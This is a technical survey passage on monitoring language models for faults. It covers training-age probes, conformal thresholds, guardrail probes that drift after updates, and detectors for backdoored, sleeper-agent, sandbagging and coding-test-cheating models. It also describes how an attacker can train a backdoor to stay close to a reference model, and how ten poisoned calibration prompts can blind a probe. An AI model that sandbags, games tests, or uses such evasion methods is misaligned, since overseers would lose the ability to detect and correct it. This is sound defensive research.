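The public Pythia checkpoints are enough to build a first version of the monitor at 410 million parameters. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the quantity to predict, which can be steps, the logarithm of steps, or tokens.
2. Choose a set of texts and run every checkpoint on exactly the same ones.
3. Average each checkpoint's activations at one layer over all the tokens, and make the results comparable between runs by aligning them or by using features that don't depend on the order of the neurons.
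4. Fit a ridge regression on some of the normal runs.
5. Use other normal runs to fit the line that corrects for regression to the mean.
6. Use a third group of normal runs to set the alarm threshold.
7. Test the monitor on planted faults and harmless changes, using runs that played no part in the earlier steps.

The choice between steps and log steps decides which errors count as large. A model at step 100,000 that looks like one at step 60,000 has a residual of −40,000 steps, while a model at step 1,000 that looks like one at step 600 has a residual of −400. On a base-10 log scale, both residuals are −0.22. Log steps work well for early faults but give little weight to late differences. Steps 10,000 to 143,000 make up 93% of a Pythia run but only 22% of the log scale (using log(1 + t), because the first checkpoint is at step 0). Tokens are proportional to steps if the batch size is constant,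 so using them matters only when comparing runs with different batch sizes.

None of the models should have trained on the texts used for the monitor. Otherwise the activations may partly reflect how recently each model trained on a text, which differs between runs because each run groups its data differently. There should also be many texts. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used only 16 pairs of prompts to measure how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests. Resampling the pairs gave 95% confidence intervals with a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the cut-off for a normal model. An age predictor needs no labelled prompts, so a developer can easily use thousands of texts.

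Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (tᵢ − b − w·zᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where zᵢ and tᵢ are the activations and true age of checkpoint i, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. After subtracting the average activations and the average age, the solution is

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀt

where Z has one row per checkpoint, t is the list of ages and I is the identity matrix. The developer can try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts the ages of runs left out of the fit. This may not be the value that detects faults best, as the brain-age studies found. But choosing λ by how well it detects known faults would make those faults part of the training data.

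### One run is one case

If a developer mixes the checkpoints of all the runs and sets aside a random fifth for testing, about 96% of the test checkpoints will have at least one neighbour from the same run in the training data. The probe can then date a checkpoint from step 71,000 just from its similarity to the same run's checkpoint from step 70,000. The test error will be small, but it will be a poor estimate of the error on a new run.

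Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) clustered the checkpoints of small image classifiers by their weights, and checkpoints of the same network tended to fall into the same cluster. The developer therefore has to hold out whole runs for testing.

Counting checkpoints also exaggerates how precisely the developer knows the error. If the residuals within a run have a correlation of ρ, then k runs with m checkpoints each are worth about

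km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases for estimating an average. The eight apparently normal runs at 410 million parameters have 1,232 checkpoints between them. If ρ is 0.5, these are worth about 16 independent cases. The same caution applies to much larger collections. *Model Zoos* (2022) released over 3.8 million saved states, but they come from 50,360 networks and sparsified copies of them.

A less obvious leak occurs when the developer picks the layer that gives the best results on the test runs, because those results will then be inflated. Rescaling the activations using averages that include the test runs can also inflate the results. A planted fault leaks information if the developer makes it from a checkpoint that the probe trained on.

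Even careful checks can miss some overlap between training and evaluation data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned a model on conversations after removing examples whose prompts appeared in their evaluation data. They later found 763 evaluation items in conversation turns that their check hadn't covered.

Eight normal runs are very few to divide between steps 4, 5 and 6. One alternative is to fit the probe on seven runs, record its residuals on the eighth, and repeat this until each run has been left out once. This gives eight held-out residuals at each age, but they come from eight slightly different probes, so the exact guarantee for the threshold described below no longer applies.

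### Simpler alarms to beat

An age alarm is worth building only if it detects something that cheaper measurements miss. The developer should compare each of these with its normal value at the same recorded age:

| Baseline | How to calculate it | What it means if the age alarm does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Read it from the log or measure it on fixed texts | The activations add nothing to the model's performance |
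| Activation norm | Take the average length of the activation vectors | The probe may only be measuring scale |
| Mahalanobis distance | Measure the distance from normal activations at that age | Predicting age is an unnecessary detour |
| Weight statistics | Take the mean, variance and quantiles of each layer's weights | Running the model on texts is unnecessary |

Weight statistics are a serious competitor to activations. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites work that used weight statistics to predict the accuracy of trained networks without any input data. Schürholt and colleagues confirmed that these statistics predict accuracy better than the raw weights do.

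Training loss is the hardest baseline to beat on the two bad Pythia runs, because it spiked in both. Van der Wal and colleagues also identified only these two runs when they flagged final test accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for models of the same size. To improve on a loss alarm, an age alarm would have to flag both runs before the loss spikes, with the same false-alarm rate as the loss alarm.

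If the developer combines two alarms that each flag 1% of normal cases, together they can flag up to 2%. To test whether the age alarm adds anything to the loss alarm, the developer could compare a loss alarm set at 1% with a combination of both alarms set at 0.5% each.

### Planted faults and harmless changes

Only two natural faults are available, so most of the test has to use planted ones. A developer could take a copy of a checkpoint and continue training it with some gradient signs flipped, fine-tune it on false documents, or replace one of its layers with the version from a much earlier checkpoint. The replaced layer should be the easiest to detect, because that part of the model has had less training than the log indicates. Damage to the output matrix alone should not raise an alarm, so if it does, something is wrong with the test.

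Ferreira and colleagues advise testing a monitor on every threat that a safety analysis has identified, because the monitor may detect some errors much better than others. Developers should therefore report detection rates separately for each kind of fault and each level of severity. An average depends mostly on how many easy faults the developer included.

The harmless changes should include at least a new random start, different hardware, lower numerical precision and a different training recipe. Some of these changes have little effect on other monitors. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of GPU and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate of a probe on those activations changed by less than 0.3% of its value. Storing a Llama model's weights at lower precision changed Messenger's measurements by at most 4.4%.

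A harder test is to apply the age predictor to models trained with a different recipe. The Pythia suite, for example, has a public second version trained on the same data with duplicate documents removed. If a predictor fitted on the original suite is badly wrong about these models, it will probably also raise false alarms after other harmless changes to the data.

### Setting the threshold

A *conformal p-value* compares the model under test directly with normal runs, without assuming that prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The developer gives each of n held-out normal runs a score, such as the size of its corrected residual at the step in question. If the new model's score is s, then

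p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is no higher than the false-alarm rate the developer will accept. If the new model is normal, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this method, but with low scores indicating an outlier.

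The guarantee requires the normal runs and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of any set of scores. Healthy runs that differ only in random seed meet this condition, but one with a different learning-rate schedule doesn't, so its p-value may be very low even though nothing is wrong. *ConfHit* (2026) states another condition, that the scoring method must not be trained on the runs that supply the comparison scores.

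With n normal runs for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 normal runs and a rate of 1% requires 99. Pythia has only eight normal runs at 410 million parameters. Even if the developer uses all eight for comparison and none for fitting, the minimum is 1/9, or about 0.11, so neither of the two bad runs could reach the usual 5% level, however large its residual. Using the 48 normal runs of all five sizes would lower the minimum to about 0.02, but the normal runs at 410 million parameters vary more than the others, so runs of different sizes may not be exchangeable.

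The 5% guarantee is also an average over the sets of normal runs that a developer might have collected. Bates and colleagues stress that it can fail for a particular set. Suppose a developer flags every model whose residual is larger than those of all 19 normal runs. If those 19 have unusually small residuals, the false-alarm rate will be above 5%. For a random set of 19, the chance that the rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven.

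Messenger's thresholds have the same problem, because they came from only 14 models. They separated normal models from those with modified or missing safety training. When Messenger left out each model in turn and recalculated the thresholds from the other 13, they classified ten of the 14 correctly. The cut-off for a normal model varied between 2.97 and 4.55 standard deviations, depending on which model was left out.

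The threshold should also depend on the model's training stage, because a predictor can be wrong at predictable times even in healthy runs. Physicists use these errors to find phase transitions, like the point where a material changes state. *Divergence of predictive model output as indication of phase transitions* (2018) trains a model to predict a known setting of a physical system, such as its temperature, and looks for the values at which the predictions diverge. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) looks for transitions in language models' outputs, including changes during Pythia's training.

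Suppose activations barely change between steps 20,000 and 60,000, change abruptly, and then barely change until step 100,000. The best prediction is about 40,000 for every checkpoint before the abrupt change and 80,000 for every one after it. A healthy model will therefore look 19,000 steps too young at step 59,000 and 19,000 steps too old at step 61,000. Comparing it with normal runs at the same step prevents a false alarm if all the runs change at the same time. If they change at different times, residuals will vary widely around the transition and the monitor will detect fewer faults there.

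### Rare faults and repeated checks

When faults are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 checks, roughly one for each checkpoint in 65 runs of 154 checkpoints, and only one involves a real fault. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will raise, on average, about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.9/100.9, or just under 0.9%.

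For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000. No developer has 11,000 normal runs of a large model from which to set a threshold that strict. Running a quick second test on every flagged checkpoint is more practical. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, precision would rise to about 45%. A second age probe on the same checkpoint wouldn't be independent, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

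The 100 false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the 65 runs. A healthy run whose predicted training stage is always slightly too early may trigger the alarm at dozens of checkpoints, while most runs never trigger it.

Checking a run repeatedly also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With 154 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, that chance would be 79%. It will be lower in practice because neighbouring residuals are similar, but the developer can't tell how much lower without looking at whole runs. The developer can instead score each normal run by its largest standardised residual at any checkpoint, and compare the new run's score with those. The conformal p-value then covers the whole run, however strongly its checkpoints are correlated.

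Combining p-values from many models needs similar care. P-values that share a set of normal cases are correlated, because an unusual set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues show that this correlation invalidates Fisher's method, a common test for whether a group contains any outliers. When there are three times as many test cases as normal ones, the method's false-alarm rate is about 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among flagged cases, remains valid on average.

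Small faults that last a long time call for a different kind of test. CUSUM, short for *cumulative sum*, adds up evidence from successive checks:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + xₖ − a)

Here xₖ is the standardised residual at check k, with its sign reversed if the developer is looking for models that seem too young. The allowance a stops ordinary noise from accumulating and is usually half the shift the developer wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes a limit h. With a = 0.5, residuals of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.6 give sums of 0.7, 0.5 and 1.6.

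Suppose a fault shifts every later residual by one standard deviation. An alarm that responds only when a single residual exceeds three standard deviations would take 44 checks on average to detect it, while CUSUM with a = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about ten. CUSUM would also raise slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 940 checks compared with one in 740. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, CUSUM would detect the fault about 34,000 steps sooner.

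These figures assume that residuals are normally distributed and independent from one check to the next, which is unrealistic for a training run. If a healthy run has looked one standard deviation too young from the start, CUSUM will flag it just as quickly as a faulty one. The developer could subtract the run's average residual over an early period known to be healthy, so that only later changes count. Setting h by running CUSUM on held-out normal runs would also be safer than relying on the standard formulas.

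### When the model changes but the probe doesn't

A developer may keep using the same probe and threshold after updating the model. Shire and Kim tested this with *guardrail probes*, which use a model's activations to flag harmful prompts. They fitted each probe on one model, set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to an updated version of the model.

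The main results cover 18 cases from 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the first group of nine cases, most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. The second group contains nine later releases and training steps, which the researchers chose by a rule they fixed before seeing any results for that group.

The probes' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones hardly changed. No AUROC moved by more than 0.006. However, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases and in two of the second nine. In one other case, it fell by about 95%. Four of the updates show the range:

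| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first of these, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average of the ratios from many random splits of the prompts. AUROC does not reflect such a change because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts pass the threshold. With normally distributed scores, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a false-alarm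 rate from 1% to 15%.

Changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explained most of the effect. In the second group, the researchers measured the probes at up to seven layers for each update, which gave 63 cases. A model that used only the average and spread matched the change in false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of all cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had changed appreciably.

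The simplest repair was to score 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold. In the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. It didn't always restore detection, though. After the Mistral-7B v0.1 update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection, because when the researchers replaced ten of them with harmful prompts that scored very high, the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts with the new threshold.

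Mapping the updated model's activations back to the old ones worked less well. In the first group, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with a ridge regression map and in six with a rotation. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reported that such maps repaired all 111 damaged probes in one test, but that result was based on AUROC.

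Duan also found that some updates damage the ranking itself. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases with LoRA fine-tuning, but in only 1.9% of cases where the update just stored the weights at lower precision. Probes for private information were the most fragile. The 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample included only two models, so the results may not apply widely.

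In Shire and Kim's study, the two groups differ in both the kind of update and how the models received their prompts, so it isn't clear why the first group did worse. The results also depend on how the probe reads the activations. In three cases in the second group, the update also changed the format of the prompts. Shire and Kim repeated these cases with activations from the last token instead of an average over tokens, choosing the layer again, and all three outcomes changed. Two of the probes then flagged less than half as many harmless prompts as before the update.

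An age monitor that judges single inputs could use the same repair. The developer would run stored normal inputs through the updated model and set a new threshold from their residuals. The repair can't work for a monitor that judges whole models, because resetting the threshold to fit the model under test would make any fault in that model look normal. The developer would instead need several healthy models that went through the same update, each from a separate training run.

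## Detecting altered models by comparison with a reference

An age predictor compares a model with one number from its training log. A monitor can instead run the same text through the model and through a trusted *reference model*, and compare all of their activations. The reference's activations serve as the prediction, so the residual is a list of numbers:

r(x) = h_r(x) − h_s(x)

where h_r(x) and h_s(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect model on an input x. This calculation doesn't use the model's age. If a fault adds d to the suspect's activations, the residual changes by the whole of −d, so the comparison covers the age probe's blind directions. It still misses damage to the output matrix alone.

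The method can miss a fault that the reference shares, because the two models' activations then match and the residual stays small. It also requires a way to match activations between the models. A fine-tuned copy keeps the neuron order of the model it started from, so the two sets of activations can be subtracted directly, but separately trained models need a map between them. The method is therefore better suited to checking a modified version of a public model than a new pretraining run, which may have no trusted reference.

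Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, and this can hide the change caused by a fault. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the activations a distance of 10 from the reference, and a fault moves them a further 3 at right angles to that change. The total difference is then √(100 + 9), or about 10.4, only 4% more than without the fault. A monitor that used the raw distance could detect the fault only if the normal distance were known to within a few per cent. Researchers have tried to solve this by training the reference to imitate the harmless changes, by filtering the difference, and by measuring it only along chosen directions.

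### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the *anchor*. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, minimising the average of

Σₗ |h_r,ₗ(x) − h_s,ₗ(x)|²

where l runs over the layers. The anchor should pick up the suspect's everyday behaviour in this way. It can't pick up what the suspect does only after a rare trigger, because the harmless prompts don't contain the trigger. The team then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ. One score adds up the distances between their activations at each layer. The other, which usually worked better, adds up 1 − cos θₗ, where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l.

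The researchers tested the method on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which they planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. One of these models replies with a Voldemort quotation if the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not if the user merely mentions the books. The other eight were public models, including a sleeper agent, a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions and a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

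An auditor wouldn't know the trigger, so the team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on ordinary subjects, and checked whether the groups related to the hidden behaviour came out on top. Their measure, nDCG, is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives the most weight to the top of the list. The table shows results for eight of the suspects, using the angle-based score:

| Suspect | Trigger prompts, in standard deviations above harmless ones | nDCG of the ranking | nDCG of a random ranking |
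|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 204.3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Political backdoor | 7.0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sleeper agent | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak backdoor (SPY Lab 3) | 64.6 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple choice | 26.3 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 22.5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

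An auditor couldn't obtain the impressive scores for trigger prompts without already knowing the trigger, so the rankings are closer to what an auditor would see. On the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, although those prompts don't set off the backdoor. On the model that fails multiple-choice tests, the multiple-choice group scored 12.7 standard deviations above average.

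The method ranks the groups for every model, even a clean one, so some group always comes first. If the scores of the 518 groups follow a normal distribution, the highest will typically be about three standard deviations above average by chance. The Harry Potter group is far beyond that. The model with the political backdoor favours redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The groups that the team highlights for it, such as prompts about education policy, scored only between 2.8 and 3.1, so an auditor couldn't tell from those scores whether the model had a backdoor. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for unaltered models, so it provides better evidence that the method shows where to look in an altered model than that it can be used to identify altered models.

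The prompts may have made the task too easy. The researchers specified a few of the groups themselves because they were close to a trigger. The training data for the planted backdoors also included near-misses, such as prompts close to the Harry Potter trigger paired with ordinary replies, to keep the backdoor from firing too often. This extra training on similar prompts may partly explain the Harry Potter group's high score. However, the groups related to one model's trigger mostly did not score highly on models with other triggers, so the high scores aren't a general property of those prompts.

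The results for public models also have other possible explanations. The model that cheats on coding tasks did almost all its extra training on tasks with automated grading. The highest-scoring group of prompts discloses how an answer will be graded, so it may have come first only because the model had trained on similar material. The trigger for the jailbreak backdoors is an arbitrary string, so there are no related prompts to find, and requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons scored highest instead. That is a useful clue, but the anchor was a separately tuned Llama-2 model, and two such models differ somewhat in what they refuse even if nobody has tampered with either.

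The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When the team audited two of the Qwen backdoors with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor, they had to add a layer that mapped Llama's activations onto Qwen's. The scores for trigger prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. For one of the two, the ten highest-scoring groups no longer included a relevant group.

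An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the public anchor. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that the attack can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. In one version, the backdoor fired on 48% of trigger prompts instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. An attacker might still accept a backdoor that works about half the time. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

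### Filtering the difference

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, keeps the original base model as the reference and filters the difference instead. The filter is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few directions, called *features*, from a large learned set. Parekh trains it on the base model's activations and applies it to the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base. He then removes the features that seem to represent writing style and measures what is left:

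S(x) = |Dec(mask(Enc(h_s(x) − h_r(x))))|²

where Enc converts the difference into features, mask sets the style features to zero and Dec converts the rest back. A high average score over 10 to 30 prompts suggests that the fine-tuning data contained something harmful.

CANARY's experiments mix harmful medical advice into benign medical examples. The main result is an AUROC of 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.997 to 1.000) when 1% of the examples are harmful. According to the abstract, this result holds across four architectures, but the experiments at 1% used only one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 5% harmful examples, three of the four architectures reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82.

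It's also unclear how many independent cases the confidence interval is based on. Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with "multiple seeds" but doesn't say how many. The AUROC seems to compare scores for individual prompts, so the interval may describe how well the result would hold for other prompts, not for other models.

The gap between the average scores of contaminated and clean models also grew oddly little, from 3.28 times their spread at 1% contamination to 3.67 times at 20%. Parekh's formula for the lowest detectable contamination assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the share of harmful examples, so it should have been twenty times as large at 20% as at 1%. His constants for the Qwen model are a rise of 25 per unit of contamination and a spread of 0.59. At 1%, these imply a gap of 0.25, or 0.42 times the spread, and an AUROC of only 0.62. Because the measured gap hardly depends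 on the amount of harmful data, it may come from some other difference between the contaminated and clean runs.

The harmless controls are the best evidence against this explanation. Parekh fine-tuned the same Qwen model on a benign legal persona and on random tokens, at the same rates as the harmful advice. The AUROC was about 0.5 in both cases, so the score doesn't respond to every change in the training data. But these controls differ from bad medical advice in subject and style as well as harmfulness. A tighter control would use good and bad answers to the same medical questions.

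Parekh also claims that no method that examines a model's output can detect contamination at these levels. He tested this by generating text and checking it for harm, which detected nothing below 7.5% contamination. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities is more sensitive. Parekh tried this on the related task of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it matched CANARY's AUROC of 0.96. He doesn't report how well it detects contaminated models, so his experiments don't show that a monitor needs activations to detect contamination.

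CANARY's AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the attacker fine-tuned with a very small LoRA adapter, which limits how far the weights can move. Parekh argues that such an adapter also limits the harm an attacker can implant, but he doesn't measure the harm in these models. The result at 1% is interesting but preliminary, because it covers one small model, the preprint includes no replication by another group, and Parekh promises the code only on publication.

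### Choosing the directions in advance

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice may start to recommend dangerous actions in ordinary conversations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to detect this during fine-tuning.

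They compare each checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning, along seven directions that stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the direction for a trait, they give the original model instructions that express the trait and instructions that contradict it, each followed by the same 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, scaled to length 1. The change in trait t at checkpoint k is then

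Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·dₜ

where dₜ is the trait's direction, and h̄ₖ and h̄₀ are the average activations of the checkpoint and the original model on 115 neutral prompts. The researchers fitted random forests to predict from the seven changes how often a checkpoint gives misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%. This alarm responds to the prediction itself, not to an error in the prediction, so the method has less in common with an age monitor than the other two.

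The main test covers 468 checkpoints from 36 fine-tuning runs, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets that played no part in the fitting. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged five of the 251 safe ones, and its AUROC was 0.989. Here is how it compares with some of the alternatives:

| Input to the predictor | Type of predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
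|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Total distance from the original model | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of the change | Ridge regression | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Ridge regression | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

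Choosing relevant traits clearly helps the random forest. With seven unrelated traits, such as formality, humour and warmth, it missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. Ridge regression, however, did worse on the seven relevant traits than on seven principal components, which can be computed without naming any traits. The list of traits also seems to matter less than one might expect, since honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same decisions as all seven, although the most useful traits varied between models.

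Even with named traits, the monitor still needs examples of the fault. The researchers trained its random forests on fine-tuning runs whose misalignment they had already measured. When they left all the harmful-advice datasets out of an enlarged set of such runs, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, and it missed 68% when they also left out a dataset that encourages dangerous sports. The monitor therefore detects one known fault better than an age predictor does, but loses the age predictor's main advantage, which is that it needs no examples of the fault.

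The safe runs in the main test were also rather easy to recognise. All 12 used one dataset of number sequences, which other researchers had designed to cause misalignment but which had little effect on these models. In a more demanding second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model twice on each set of 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. CANARY lacks this kind of control. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the seven traits 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did, so distance from the reference would be a poor alarm. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of safe ones.

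The monitor rarely gives advance warning. In four of the main test's 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the measured rate of misaligned answers passed 6%. In 16 runs it did so at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it did so later. Its main benefit is that it takes little compute, so a developer can check activations at every checkpoint and run a full behavioural test only when the monitor raises an alarm.

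The detector is also sensitive to how the developer trains the model. The researchers fitted it on runs with LoRA adapters. On runs that updated all the weights, it still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the original threshold. The random forest missed all the dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model when it was applied without refitting, and 16.4% of them after it was refitted on that model's own runs.

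The monitor failed to detect misalignment that was already present before fine-tuning began, and this was the failure that refitting on new calibration data couldn't repair. The monitor measures change from the starting model, so it misses faults the starting model already has. Nghiem and colleagues didn't test the monitor on deliberately hidden backdoors.

### Are the test models too easy?

Most of the evidence for each of the three methods comes from models that researchers damaged on purpose, often called *model organisms*. A detector may do well on these models because the damage is unusually easy to see. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give the best reason to worry about this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as stating a false fact as true,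 giving risky financial advice or expressing a love of cats.

The researchers took 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, ran them through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these average differences into words, typically 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For the model trained to express a love of cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the differences to a model's activations while it generated text also made the text resemble the fine-tuning data.

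The team gave this information to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases after asking the models at most five questions. Without the activation differences, it succeeded in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The traces of the narrow fine-tuning were still clear when the team used the base model as the reference instead of the chat model from which the fine-tuning had started, even though the difference then also contained all the changes from ordinary chat training.

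The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by predicting text about baking whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the average difference with the base model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. In two of them, the loss on unrelated text fell, as one would expect if the models had learned to predict text about their training topic too often.

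Broader training leaves much weaker traces. Ordinary chat training produced few or no readable ones. In models that had learned false facts from 40,000 documents, adding just 4,000 ordinary pretraining texts weakened the traces considerably. With 80,000 such texts, the steered outputs were close to those of a normal model. Mixing in other data also made the models learn the false facts less firmly, which accounts for part of the drop in traces. Learning weakened most in Llama 3.2 1B and much less in the other two models.

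Of the three detectors, trait-space monitoring is the most vulnerable to this objection, because most of its dangerous runs used 1,000 examples of a single kind of bad advice. The extreme-sports experiment shows that the monitor responds to more than narrowness, since both sets of answers were equally narrow. But it doesn't show that the monitor would detect the same bad advice in a large and varied dataset.

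The objection is weaker for activation-matched fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoored models on data that was 90% ordinary instructions, a much greater dilution than Minder and colleagues tried. Their scores also come from prompts close to the trigger, where a trace might survive even if it had vanished from unrelated text. Still, they warn that their own models may be easier to detect than ones with naturally occurring faults. Their weakest results were for political censorship, the only behaviour in the study that nobody had planted for research.

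CANARY's 1% result is hard to reconcile with these findings. If readable traces come from an idea that all the training examples share, a harmful idea in one example out of a hundred should leave only a weak trace. The examples' shared subject, medicine, can't explain the difference, because the clean models were also trained on medical examples.

Researchers disagree about how to make test models more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data. It recommends training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate, then averaging the resulting weights with those of the base model. The paper found that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how well auditing tools work on it, but it doesn't show that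 realism causes the difference.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that scores on test models are informative only if the training method hasn't made the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to detect. To address this, a developer could test any of the three detectors, or an age monitor, on models given the same fault by several methods, and report the results for each. *AuditBench* (2026) does something similar for auditing tools, comparing them across different hidden behaviours and training methods, on models trained not to disclose those behaviours.

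### Predicting one layer from another

A trusted model can also supply a reference in a different form, through predictors like nambor's, which estimate one layer's activations from those of the layer below. If f is a predictor fitted on the trusted model, its error on a suspect model is

r = f(hₗ) − hₗ₊₁

where hₗ and hₗ₊₁ are now the suspect's own activations at two successive layers. This could help to locate a fault. If a fault changes the calculation in one layer and the later layers work as before, only the prediction for that layer should fail. By contrast, a direct comparison with the trusted model would show a difference in that layer and probably in all the later ones.

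nambor's predictors are linear and cover two small language models. *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* provides a nonlinear version, a network with 26.2 million parameters that predicts layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B from layer 7. The cosine of the angle between its predictions and the true activations is 0.937. That sounds nearly perfect, but at that angle the error is at least 35% as long as the activations themselves, since √(1 − 0.937²) is about 0.35. A small fault could easily disappear in an error of that size unless the developer knew how the error normally varies.

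Neither release includes a test on altered models, so there is no evidence yet of how well these predictors detect alterations. A developer could test them on the models that Haselhorst and colleagues audited, many of which are public. A developer could also use the predictors on an unaltered model, to flag individual inputs with unusually large prediction errors.

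## Detecting unusual inputs to a fixed model

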